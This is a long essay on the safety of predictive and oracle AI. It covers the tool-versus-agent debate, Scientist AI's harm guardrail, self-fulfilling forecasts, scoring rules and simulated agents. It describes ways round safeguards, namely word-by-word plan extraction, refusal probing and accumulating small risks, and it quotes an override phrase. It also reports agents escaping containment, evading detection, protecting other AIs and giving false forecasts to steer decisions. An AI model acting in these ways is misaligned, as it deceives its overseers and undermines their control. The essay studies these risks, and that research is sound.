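Karnofsky's program predicts the result of an action, not of a report, so it would use the 60% and 90% figures. It would rank AI control above the new schedule, as Armstrong expected, but the misleading description would have no advantage over the honest one. A program that scores reports by what happens after people read them would choose the misleading description, which scores 81%.

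Armstrong had assumed scoring of this second kind in *Tools versus agents*. He discussed a plan that begins by killing named people one after another. People would stop after the first deaths, so the plan would fail and the tool would not propose it. He concluded that the tool would offer only plans that people couldn't stop, or wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. His conclusion follows if the program predicts how far people will go with each plan, but not if it scores plans as though someone had completed them.

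The four steps do not require the AI to want anything. Armstrong wrote in 2012 that the AI "may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences" for using it in particular ways. In literal terms, plans that use the AI rank high. If the hospital rejects such a plan, Karnofsky's program can display the next one, and nothing in the program works to bring the first one back. Wanting matters only for Armstrong's further suggestion that a tool might conceal what its plan would do. Concealment requires a program that selects reports for their effects, and Armstrong said it would depend on how people had programmed the tool's preferences.

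A commenter asked Armstrong how he decided that he understood a hypothetical system well enough to discuss how it might fail. Armstrong answered that the argument certainly holds in a toy setup with one clear tool and one clear agent, but that finding out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project. The argument is therefore a good reason not to let a very capable system rank open-ended plans and then carry out the top-ranked one without study, but it doesn't show that every tool would become an agent.

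### Asking Scientist AI to cure cancer

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies this objection to Scientist AI. It predicts that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, would output a sequence of steps that could include making an agent to cure it. The post refers to Yudkowsky's old writing about tools, but the mechanism it describes is Armstrong's.

The Predictor accepts only statements that are true or false, so it can't accept "How can cancer be cured?" It could accept "If the institute carries out plan X, most patients with this cancer will survive for ten years", and might return a probability of 0.03. It doesn't compare X with other plans, and X includes building an agent only if someone wrote that into the plan. Armstrong's argument therefore fails for a single query of this kind.

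Someone still has to supply X. If cancer researchers write it, they know what it contains but can submit only treatments they have thought of. A program could instead generate thousands of plans, query the Predictor about each and display the one with the highest probability. This would recreate Karnofsky's loop, and Armstrong's argument would apply to the whole system even though the Predictor had not changed.

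An AI agent could also write the plans. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agentic scaffold that might propose installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty, and another part of the system compares these with fixed safety thresholds before the patch is installed. The Predictor then has to find the dangers in an agent's proposal.

A user might even extract a plan by asking only true-or-false questions. If "most likely" is defined precisely, "The plan most likely to cure this cancer begins with the word 'build'" is either true or false, and the user could continue word by word. Twenty certain yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million plans. To answer such questions well, the Predictor would have to consider many plans, because each question is about the best one. The Predictor might be too uncertain to help, but the true-or-false format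 does not stop a user from trying.

### Judging a predicted document

To ask a conditioned predictor the cancer question, a user would give it a context to continue, such as the title of a future medical paper. The predictor selects a continuation by how likely it is, not by how well the plan in it would work, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply directly. The predicted paper might still recommend an AI agent if a real paper with that title probably would.

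The reader then has to judge the paper, just as the user of Armstrong's tool has to judge a summary. Armstrong wrote that the ability to summarize is "nearly the entirety of the problem". A predictor has an advantage because its training did not select text for how well it persuades this particular reader. But human authors often write to persuade, and some exaggerate or make mistakes, so an accurate predictor will produce papers with the same faults.

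Suppose 10% of the predicted papers describe a treatment that works, and reviewers accept 90% of those papers and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 papers, they will accept 90 that are right and 180 that are wrong, so two thirds of the accepted papers will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but when good answers are rare, even fairly careful reviewers accept many bad ones.

Generating more papers doesn't raise the proportion that describe an effective treatment. It can make things worse if the user keeps only the most convincing paper, because the user then selects for persuasiveness even though the predictor didn't. The user could add favourable reviews to the context, but these are only text the user supplied. They help only if they lead the predictor to infer a situation in which the treatment works, and if its model of medicine is good enough to describe that treatment.

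### The guardrail

Karnofsky's program had no step that predicted what people would do with its report. Scientist AI adds one. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to compare the risk of harm after releasing it with the risk after withholding it. Bengio and colleagues define the added risk, written here as Δ, by

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, release *q*) − logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, withhold *q*),

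where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

*H* is an event the designers have defined as harmful, *c* is the context, and *q* is the answer. The formula treats any decrease in risk as zero. If Δ reaches a chosen threshold α, the scaffold returns "no prediction".

LawZero illustrates this with a user who submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the statement a probability of 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause an event on the designers' list of harms. LawZero considers a 30% risk far too high, so the user receives no prediction.

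The formula also requires the risk if the system withholds the answer, which the example doesn't give. If that risk were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7. If it were 29%, because the user would probably succeed anyway, Δ would be only about 0.05, and the guardrail might let the answer through.

The logit makes the test strict about rare events. An answer that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 100,000 has a Δ of about 2.3. One that raises the chance of harm from 30% to 40% has a Δ of 0.44, although it adds far more expected harm if the events are equally bad. With α = 1, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second. Designers would therefore need to choose α with the baseline risk in mind.

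The guardrail selects outputs for their effects, so in this narrow respect the scaffold acts as an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that it is "intentionally consequence-sensitive", but they put the rule in code that people can inspect and keep it out of the Predictor's training. The guardrail can only release or withhold the Predictor's answer, so it can't replace a true 2% with a false 60% that would have better results. This avoids the part of Yudkowsky's dilemma in which a program gains by reporting falsehoods, although predictions that change their own accuracy need a further rule.

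In the disease example, the patient might submit "I will die within a year". If the designers had listed suicide as a harm, and the Predictor predicted that reporting a high probability would make suicide much more likely, the guardrail would withhold the probability. The 2012 reply kept the program from deliberately choosing a harmful report, and the guardrail is also meant to catch an honest report that would do harm.

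In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using the same check as a guardrail on the actions and answers of other AI systems. Safety rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so the guardrail would estimate the chance that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a rule. They also suggested that it reject questions with extremely unlikely premises. A conditional probability is undefined if the condition has probability zero, so an estimate for such a question could be meaningless.

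### Where the guardrail could fail

The designers have to specify the harms the guardrail checks for. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that their definition, *H*, doesn't have to be that good, because only the guardrail uses it and the training process never optimizes for it. This is reasonable when people write the plans, but a powerful search program can keep generating plans until one passes. A guardrail that misses 1% of harmful plans would let through about ten out of every 1,000.

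The Predictor produces both the answer and the estimate of harm used to check it, so both can miss a danger that isn't evident from the data. The main safety theorem concerns a Predictor whose errors are coordinated in a way that sustains serious harm. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The guarantee doesn't cover misuse either, even though LawZero's toxin example looks like a case of it. LawZero expects that familiar tricks for getting around safety rules will probably work less well on Scientist AI. For example, the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words, not as an order. LawZero also says the question needs more study. A person who controls the scaffold could remove the guardrail. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists misuse among Bostrom's concerns about oracles, and in 2011 Karnofsky feared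 malicious users more than the machine itself.

A refusal can reveal information. If the system gives low probabilities for recipes that fail but refuses to answer about those that might work, a user can try variations until it refuses. The formula doesn't count this as added risk, because the baseline already includes the consequences of withholding an answer.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the chance of harm starts at one in 1,000 and each of 50 answers raises its log-odds by 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 per answer would allow all of them, but if the increases add, the chance of harm ends at about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a fixed budget of risk for a series of answers, which they leave to future work. Enforcing a budget would also require recognizing when several accounts belong to one user.

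Finally, the method assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. A doctor who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together may have to treat the patient immediately, and getting no answer could be fatal for the patient. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis of the threshold. For an agent that is already operating, the designers also have to choose a safe default action, since doing nothing may not be safe.

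### Answers that people can check

Some answers need neither a trustworthy explanation nor a prediction of their effects on the reader. Gwern's essay credits Bostrom with observing that people can check an oracle's answers to certain problems with little effort. These include problems in the class NP, for which a computer can verify a proposed solution quickly even if finding one is very hard.

In 2012, a commenter under *Tools versus agents* proposed a "Math Oracle", an agent that would receive only a set of axioms and a statement, and try to output a proof or disproof as fast as possible. It would return to its original state after each run, so it could not collect knowledge about the world. Another participant replied that such a system would be useful but wouldn't change the world if it had only general axioms, that adding knowledge of physics would make it more useful, and that detailed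 knowledge of people could make it very dangerous.

A proof checker removes most of the reporting problem for formal proofs, including those AI systems produced in 2026, though mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In the earlier example of the predicted papers, the checker would reduce the share of wrong answers that pass from 20% to practically zero.

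Yudkowsky's DNA sequence is harder to check. A laboratory can test whether the protein folds as predicted and kills cancer cells, and a clinical trial can test whether patients recover. These checks take months or years and could still miss a side effect that appears decades later. A plan to reorganize a country's economy is even harder to check, because a trial in one town would not show how the whole country would respond.

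When answers take a lot of work to check, people could check a random sample, as Bostrom also suggested. This works well for estimating how often a system makes ordinary mistakes. But if one of 100 answers is catastrophic, checking ten at random gives a 10% chance of finding it. Armstrong thought that spot-checks of a tool's summaries would be better than nothing, but "hardly weighty as a security measure".

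## Can predictions steer the events they describe?

A forecast contains no recommendation, but people may act on it in ways that decide whether it comes true. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning, but investors do respond to a warning about a market. Similarly, if doctors expect a patient to die and therefore don't attempt resuscitation, the patient's death seems to confirm the expectation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictive models, reports that medical researchers have observed such self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions.

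### The argument of 2011 and 2012

*A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012) raised the worry that a powerful AI predictor might exploit this effect. It appeared on LessWrong on 9 March, two months before Karnofsky's post, and drew on an old draft by Daniel Dewey. A commenter credited the idea to the forum user roystgnr, who had described it in April 2011, a month before Karnofsky and Tallinn's telephone call.

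The taxonomy separates oracles that pursue goals from systems that merely compute answers. The second group includes "Question-Answerers", which answer questions using data about the world, and "Predictors", which assign probabilities to future data. Muehlhauser's argument about Predictors runs as follows:

1. A strong enough predictor, given enough data, will find that the best model of the world includes the predictor itself and the question it is answering.
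2. In that model, later events depend on the answer, because people read it.
3. The probability of an event therefore depends on the probability that the predictor is about to announce.
4. The predictor ends up with answers that make themselves accurate, so it has "an implicit goal that the world ought to match its predictions".

Several commenters doubted the last step. One described the predictor as looking for a fixed point, an answer that stays correct after people hear it, and asked what it would do if there were several such answers or none. Another saw nothing in standard methods of inference that would make a system "want" its predictions to be right. A third pointed out that choosing the most accurate self-fulfilling answer requires an extra rule, which a programmer could leave out.

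The same argument came up in May 2012 in the comments on Karnofsky's post. A participant replied that the danger arises only if the system is designed to evaluate how accurate each possible answer would be if announced. Engineers who already had a good predictor would have little reason to build such a system around it.

Nothing in Karnofsky and Yudkowsky's exchange is as exact. Yudkowsky's example of the patient who dies after a discouraging report comes closest, but the program in it chooses its reports using a rule about the reader's beliefs, whereas Muehlhauser's predictor only assigns probabilities. Later researchers have tended to overlook this early discussion. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), for example, dates concern about oracles that affect outcomes to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke, six years after roystgnr's comment.

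### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose an AI publishes *p*, its estimate of the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this week. If *p* is above 0.5, the forecast frightens people and the probability of a run is 0.98. If *p* is 0.5 or less, or nobody sees a forecast, the probability is 0.10.

Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of a run after the AI publishes *p*. A forecast is self-consistent if *p* = *f*(*p*). Both 0.98 and 0.10 satisfy this equation, so an honest forecaster could publish either and be right about the risk.

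A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the run happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The expected error is

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The term (*p* − *f*(*p*))² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and is zero for a self-consistent forecast. The term *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the probability of a run is one half. The forecasts 0.98 and 0.10 are both self-consistent, so their expected errors are 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Training that rewards accuracy after publication therefore favours the forecast of 0.98, which ruins the bank, because it makes the outcome more predictable.

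Hubinger and colleagues generalize this point. A predictor that selects forecasts for their realized accuracy would push the world towards predictability, and living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They also consider the hope that people would refuse to bring about a bad prediction. In their example, a stock is forecast to fall, and each owner does better by selling early even though everyone would prefer it to rise. If people do reject futures that look bad, selecting for accuracy favours predictable futures that look good, but people judge the distant future poorly.

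Training on old records gives a different result. Suppose the developers train the model on records of 1,000 similar banks, 100 of which suffered runs, and nobody outside the laboratory sees its forecasts during training. Forecasting 0.10 for each bank gives an average error of 0.09, while forecasting 0.98 gives about 0.86. The forecasts cannot change what happened, so training favours 0.10.

This removes the reward for steering, but forecasts can still influence events. At a weaker bank, the probability of a run might be 0.60 if nobody publishes a forecast. A model trained on old records would correctly estimate 0.60, and publishing that number would raise the probability to 0.98. The depositors still lose their money, even though the model did not select the forecast for its effect.

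### Asking about a world without the forecast

A commenter under Muehlhauser's post suggested attaching a random number generator to the predictor so that, with some small probability, it would output "no predictions today". The predictor would always answer as if this had happened. Armstrong later proposed a similar device, a "scrubber" that occasionally erases the AI's message before anyone reads it. In 2017, he and O'Rorke developed the idea into the counterfactual oracle, which is asked what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

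In training, the procedure would work like this:

1. The oracle writes a forecast.
2. A random device erases it, say once in every 100 cases, before anyone can read it.
3. If the device erases the forecast, the developers wait for the event and train the oracle on its error.
4. If people read the forecast, the developers do not train the oracle on the outcome.

The sound bank in the example has a 0.10 probability of a run in every erased case, whatever the forecast was, so a forecast of 0.10 scores best. The method is slow, because 1,000 scored forecasts would take about 100,000 questions. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, added that the method doesn't require a system with a utility function. An ordinary program that predicts the next item in a sequence can answer counterfactually too.

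The main objection is that the answer describes a world in which nobody received advice. Roystgnr thought the random silence was a good idea, but expected it to fail as society came to rely on predictors. If governments and businesses made most of their decisions with a predictor's help, it might keep reporting that the economy would crash without predictors. Another commenter noted that people who receive no forecast may wait another day, so the answer would not show what would happen if they acted.

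The objection matters more for some events than for others, as an example with three hypothetical banks shows. In the third bank's case, a published warning above 0.5 prompts the central bank to step in.

| Bank | Chance of a run with no forecast, or one of 0.5 or less | Chance after a forecast above 0.5 | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 98% | 0.10 and 0.98 |
| Weak | 60% | 98% | 0.98 |
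| Rescuable | 80% | 5% | None |

A counterfactual oracle would answer 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80. Once people read these answers, only the one about the sound bank remains accurate. The warning about the weak bank makes a run nearly certain, and the warning about the rescuable bank prevents one. Levmore calls forecasts that prevent what they predict self-negating.

In reply to Armstrong, a commenter suggested a series of oracles, each of which predicts what would happen if people read the previous one's answer. For the weak bank, the series begins 0.60, 0.98, 0.98, so it settles on a self-consistent forecast of 0.98. For the rescuable bank, it alternates between 0.80 and 0.05 forever. The commenter also warned that when there are several self-consistent answers, subtle feedback would determine which one the series reaches.

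### Can a conditioned predictor ignore itself?

Someone conditioning a predictive model cannot train it on erased forecasts, but can try to describe a world in which nobody reads the model's output. Hubinger and colleagues found this harder than it seems. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the description may make an unusual explanation more probable, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. The model might then output text that such an AI would write.

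They preferred a context in which people promise in advance to ignore the predictor if a truly random device gives a certain result, and the device then gives that result. Such a promise is plausible, and no AI could manipulate a truly random number. But a user can condition only on observations, so the model could still infer that someone tampered with the device.

Other predictors cause a further problem. Suppose two laboratories train very similar models, and people ignore the first model's forecast but read the second's. The first model could treat its own answer as evidence of what the similar second model will publish. If both gave the same self-fulfilling forecast, people's response to the second would make both accurate. Researchers call such links "acausal" because neither model's output causes the other's. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the predicted world would probably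 have to contain no powerful AI at all, not just no hostile AI.

They were more hopeful about limiting questions to the past, which a forecast cannot change. For example, a model trained on data up to 2020 could predict events between 2020 and its own completion. This limits both the training data and the questions. The model might also treat its own existence as evidence, and predict only histories that lead to its construction. A user could instead train a model on recent data and ask about an altered past, but the model might then treat the request as fiction or as evidence of deception.

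### Changing how forecasts are scored

Instead of hiding forecasts, developers could look for a scoring rule that rewards honesty even when people read the forecasts. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if an honest forecast always gets the best expected score when forecasts cannot affect events. Squared error is strictly proper, but the bank example shows that it can favour the worse of two honest forecasts.

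It can also favour a dishonest one. Suppose a run has a probability of 0.3 + 0.5*p* after the AI publishes *p*, so every extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the risk. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.60, with an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability rises to 0.80 and the forecast is wrong only 20% of the time, for an expected error of 0.20. The false forecast has the lower expected error because it makes the event more predictable, which more than offsets the penalty for overstating the risk.

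*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast can score best if forecasts influence events in certain ways. For yes-or-no questions, if that influence has a known limit, designers can adjust the rule so that the best-scoring forecast comes as close as they like to a self-consistent one, meaning one that is still accurate after it has influenced the event. No such adjustment works in general for questions with three or more possible answers. Even when the adjustment works, a self-consistent forecast can still cause the event it predicts, such as a bank run.

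*Joint Scoring Rules* deals with a related case, in which someone asks for a forecast for each available action and then picks the action with the best prospects. Suppose a central bank can offer loans, after which a run has a 30% chance, or make a speech, after which it has a 98% chance. A forecaster scored by squared error does best if the bank makes the speech, since its expected error is then 0.0196 instead of 0.21. It can get the bank to choose the speech by truthfully reporting 98% for the speech and falsely reporting 100% for the loans. Nobody discovers the false report, because the bank never offers the loans.

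In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that a decision-maker who relies on one forecaster and always takes the action that looks best cannot avoid this kind of problem. Later work showed that choosing at random, with some chance of taking even the worst-looking action, would restore honesty. But people may be unwilling to take a disastrous action on purpose, and if they do so only very rarely, training needs an enormous number of cases.

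*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making forecasters compete, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. Steering the bank towards a predictable disaster then helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. If a rival truthfully reports 30% for the loans and the bank acts on the more hopeful forecast, the bank offers the loans. The rival's expected error is then 0.21, while the forecaster who reported 100% has an expected error of 0.70. Competition therefore penalises the lie, at least if the forecasters don't coordinate. This is an improvement for choices between actions, but training still scores the forecasters on events that their forecasts helped to bring about.

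Designers could instead let the forecaster choose the action and reward it for how good the result is. The reward would then no longer favor a predictable disaster, but the forecaster would have become an agent, and its designers would have to specify what counts as a good result. Hubinger and colleagues make the same objection to rewarding predictions that lead to desirable outcomes.

### Consequence invariance

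Bengio and colleagues avoid scoring forecasts by what happens after people read them. Under consequence invariance, a forecast's actual, predicted or desired consequences must not influence the training objective, the rule that updates the network or the choice between saved versions.

The ban on choosing between saved versions in this way closes a gap that developers could easily leave open. Suppose a company trains two models on the same old records, and a small difference makes one publish 0.10 for sound banks and the other 0.98. The company tests both for a year on comparable banks, intending to keep the more accurate one. Their measured errors would be about 0.09 and 0.02, so the company would keep the second model, which causes runs, even though neither model had a goal and nobody intended to select for steering.

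A Predictor that satisfies the rule may still forecast its own influence. Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an intervention, something that the surrounding system sets from outside, and write it with the symbol "do". The Predictor can then estimate

*Q*(run | do(publish *q*))

for any number *q*. For the sound bank, it should return 0.10 when *q* is 0.10 and 0.98 when *q* is 0.98. Both estimates are part of one well-defined posterior, so the Predictor never has to choose between them. During training, no signal may flow back from the imagined consequences into the network's estimates.

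The scaffold chooses which value of *q* to publish. It looks for values that would equal the Predictor's estimate if published, and if it finds several, it picks one by explicit rules that people can audit. These rules may favour the value with the lowest predicted chance of harm. For the sound bank, the scaffold would publish 0.10. For the weak bank, the only self-consistent value is 0.98, and the guardrail would probably withhold it because publication raises the risk from 60% to 98%.

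For the rescuable bank, no answer is self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can then publish the number that comes closest, which here is 0.50. It differs from the resulting 80% risk by 30 percentage points, while every number above 0.50 misses by more than 45. But 0.50 is too low to bring in the central bank, so the run probably happens. A forecast of 0.51 would reduce the risk to 5%, but it would be badly wrong by the scaffold's own estimate. The proposal allows both closeness and predicted harm as criteria, so the designers have to decide which comes first.

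The scaffold here, like the guardrail, selects an output for its effects, using a rule that people can read and change. This is the strongest part of the proposal, but it also gives whoever writes the rule considerable power. If millions of people rely on the forecasts, a rule that favors one self-consistent answer over another could move markets and elections.

### A mathematical version of the requirement

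Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of consequence invariance based on symmetry. If two possible futures follow equally well from the past and the prior treats them alike, then swapping them should not change the Predictor's answers or the training process.

In one of their examples, a number *z* moves one step left or right at each moment. The chance of a step right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is self-consistent, so a system could push *z* almost anywhere without publishing a false probability. To bring *z* to 5, for instance, it would forecast 3/4 whenever *z* was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

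Left and right are symmetrical here, so an invariant Predictor that forecasts 3/4 at *z* = 3 must forecast 1/4 at *z* = −3. This prevents it from steering towards 5, which would require forecasting 3/4 at both places. It could still steer towards 0, because forecasting 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3 respects the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's language can express.

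The mathematical version probably offers little protection in the bank example, because a run and a quiet week are not symmetric and the prior would rarely treat them alike. The protection in that case comes from the simpler rule against rewarding the consequences of predictions. How the two versions relate in general is still an open question.

### Would a general predictor steer anyway?

The most persuasive reply to the 2012 argument is that training on fixed records never rewards steering. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, but point out that such training never penalizes it either. The model's own forecasts changed none of the recorded events, so the records include no case where it went wrong by taking its influence into account. Its behavior after release depends on how it generalizes. Old text includes forecasts by people who considered how others would react to what they predicted,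 and a good predictor learns to imitate or model that reasoning.

Some writers on AI safety think a very general predictor would learn to steer the events it predicts. They argue that training shapes thousands of internal choices, such as which inputs to examine and which calculations to run, to serve accuracy. Once the system could influence events, it would naturally use that ability to serve accuracy too. Such a system would also behave perfectly during training, because it could tell that nobody was acting on its forecasts.

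Critics reply that this assumes a system that already schemes and doesn't explain how training would produce one. An early, imperfect version would sometimes mistake training for real use. If it answered 0.98 for a sound bank in only 1% of training cases, its average error would rise from 0.09 to about 0.098, and training would weaken whatever caused the mistake. Steering earns no reward on old records, so nothing would offset the added error. They add that a system that behaves well in training and then steers fits the records no better than one that behaves well and then crashes.

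The critics make the stronger case that steering should not be expected. Their argument does not rule out a system that can already reliably tell when it is being trained by the time it first acquires a goal, but that is a question about inner optimizers. Hudson and colleagues are similarly cautious in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, where they consider an oracle that ignores both the causal and acausal effects of its predictions ideal for safety but unlikely. Accuracy on past data does not determine whether an oracle has this property, so developers would need some other way to produce it and test for it.

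### When forecasts enter later training data

The reply also assumes that the records are free of the model's influence. In 2023 Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argued in *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* that this assumption becomes less accurate over time. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an organism can reduce the gap between what it expects and what it senses by changing either its expectations or the world. A language model in training changes only its expectations. But people publish its output and react to it, and developers train later models on the results. Kulveit and Hadshar expected models to become more like agents as this feedback loop tightened.

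Hubinger and colleagues mention the same possibility in a footnote. Once the training data include the effects of a close predecessor's forecasts, they contain something similar to self-reference. A later model then predicts those data better if it represents how forecasts by systems like itself affect events. Training on these data teaches the later model about its own influence, which older records did not cover, but does not reward the model for causing anything.

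Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add observed consequences to the training data for a later Predictor. Suppose the first Predictor wrongly publishes a 0.98 probability of a run for 200 out of 1,000 sound banks. About 196 of those banks then suffer runs, along with 80 of the other 800. If the new data record the runs but not the forecasts, the next Predictor will learn a risk of 27.6% instead of 10%. Self-fulfilling mistakes can survive retraining because they produce data that support them, even if no Predictor is ever rewarded for steering.

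Recording the forecasts as well helps, but may not be enough. The data would show runs at 98% of the banks that received a warning and 10% of the others. That could be because the warnings caused the runs or because the first Predictor had recognized weak banks. If the scaffold had withheld 20 of the 200 warnings at random, about two of those 20 banks would have had runs under the first explanation and nearly all of them under the second. Random erasure would thus be an experiment that keeps later data informative. Bengio and colleagues suggest doing something similar on a small scale by creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

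Bengio and colleagues' guarantee still applies to each separate training run. The data are fixed before the run begins, so the Predictor gains nothing in that run by influencing what developers collect later. But the safety argument also assumes that the data are neutral, and a series of Predictors could make them less neutral without any developer breaking a rule. Bengio and colleagues assume that the data are not deliberately engineered and leave the interaction of several Predictors to future work, so they have not shown that the guarantee holds across generations.

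The risk also depends on how soon the system trains on events that its forecasts may have influenced. If training runs are a year apart, people have time to compare the new records with cases in which nobody saw a forecast. Bengio hopes to use continual learning, which would let the system learn from new observations sooner but leave less time for that comparison.

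## Can a predictor contain an agent, either a simulated one or its own?

A predictor that gains nothing by steering events can still produce text that serves an agent's aims. It may be imitating an author who has those aims, or training may have given it a goal of its own that nobody specified. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky said little about either danger in 2012, when they were discussing a program that people would write by hand. Both dangers arise because developers train a network on data without knowing exactly what it learns.

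### Characters in predicted text

People write to persuade, sell, threaten and coordinate, so their text reflects their goals. To predict the next line of a negotiation well, a model has to represent what each side wants. If a program then samples from the predictions, it produces text in which each side keeps pursuing what it wants. Fornasiere and colleagues observe that a language model often behaves like an agent simply "because humans are agents", especially when the context sets a goal.

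The model picks each word by how likely it is, so it isn't an agent itself. That matters little once a scaffold can email its text, because if a character in the text decides to threaten someone, the scaffold can send that person a real threat. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a person trying as hard as possible to mimic a hostile superintelligence. Nobody should trust that person's output, even though the person is not superintelligent.

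Ordinary chatbots already come close to this situation. Given a prompt that ends with "AI:", a predictor predicts what an AI would write next. Step-by-step reasoning raises the same issue, because the model is predicting some reasoner's next thought. Hubinger and colleagues argue that users can trust the reasoning only if they know which kind of reasoner the model is predicting at each step.

### When the best author would be an AI

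Conditioning runs into this danger when a user asks for work that people could hardly produce. Suppose a predictor represents a world in which AI systems write 10% of research papers. One in 100 of the AI papers reaches the quality the user wants, but only one in 100,000 of the human papers does. Out of 10 million papers, AI systems then write 1 million, of which 10,000 are good enough. People write 9 million, of which 90 are good enough. By Bayes' rule,

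P(AI author | required quality) = (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99.

An accurate predictor will almost always continue with its guess at what an AI would write, even though the user never mentioned AI, because AI systems reach the high standard much more often than people do. If both reached it equally often, the probability of an AI author would stay at 10%. Given the difference, the probability would be about 50% even if AI systems wrote only one paper in 1,000, and it would fall below 1% only if they wrote fewer than about one in 100,000.

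An AI author need not be hostile, but if one in 20 AI systems is hostile and as capable as the rest, about five of every 100 generated papers will imitate a hostile author. The reader may not be able to tell which five, since a hostile system trying to get its work used would make it look helpful. An accurate predictor will also reproduce the hidden flaws in that work. The predictor's own ability limits the danger, because it can only write what it can work out itself. A weak predictor will produce a poor imitation of a brilliant schemer.

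### Keeping AI authors out of the prediction

Hubinger and colleagues mainly want users to ask for the work of people in a world without AI. They suggest several ways to do this, each with its own difficulty:

- **Asking for less.** They aim for work at or slightly above human level, which a user could extend by having the model predict many long research projects. This lowers the advantage of AI authors in the calculation above, but gives up any ability the model has beyond that level.
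- **Staying in the present.** The user can ask about an altered version of today's world, in which few AI systems could have done the work. But if nobody today could plausibly do it either, the model may simply predict that the attempt fails.
- **Filtering the training data.** Developers could delete whatever makes the requested situation look implausible. The model might then learn to predict the filter, and infer what the developers removed.
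- **Labelling sources and dates.** Developers would commit themselves never to put a false label into the training data. Users could still attach false labels to their requests later. The model might nevertheless suspect a mistake or a forgery, because a label is only another observation.

Staying in the present can even backfire. Suppose the chance that people solve some problem this year is one in 10 million, and the chance that a hidden AI has written a convincing solution is one in a million. If the context reports a solution, a hidden AI is then ten times as likely an explanation as human success. Hubinger and colleagues note that there may be a milder explanation, such as a world in which the research field is further along. The model would give this explanation more weight if it were more probable than a hidden AI, which limits how strange the predicted world can become.

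None of these remedies lets the user confirm which author the model is predicting, because the model infers the author from the context and the user sees only the text.

### Evidence from trained models

Systems released in 2025 and 2026 show behaviour that imitation could explain. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. *AI Safety* discusses peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs, even though this puts itself at risk. This doesn't help with the user's task, so a reward for completing tasks does not obviously explain it. Imitation could, because human writing is full of loyalty to one's own group.

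A 2025 experiment offers cleaner evidence about characters. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gives users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. One natural explanation is that only the first set of examples made a malicious character more likely.

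LawZero also cites an Anthropic finding that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way. If so, training on warnings about dangerous AI could also make a model more dangerous.

These findings don't show how much of the problem comes from imitation, because the models had all been further trained as assistants, and some of that training rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Bengio and colleagues think that predicting human text plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives, and that training on human ratings makes the problem worse. An experiment on a model trained only to predict text would separate the two causes better.

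### Recording claims as claims

Scientist AI addresses the problem of imitated characters through contextualization, which rewrites source material before the Predictor trains on it. Every record has to be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act is the fact that a named source expressed something at a certain time and place. The program should record a communication act in most cases, and always when it lacks a measurement or proof.

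Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from the Flat Earth Society, which takes two forms:

- **As a claim:** In 2025, the Flat Earth Society stated on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². This is true, and it enters the training data.
- **As a possible fact:** The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². This does not enter the training data as an observation. The Predictor has to estimate its probability, which should be close to zero.

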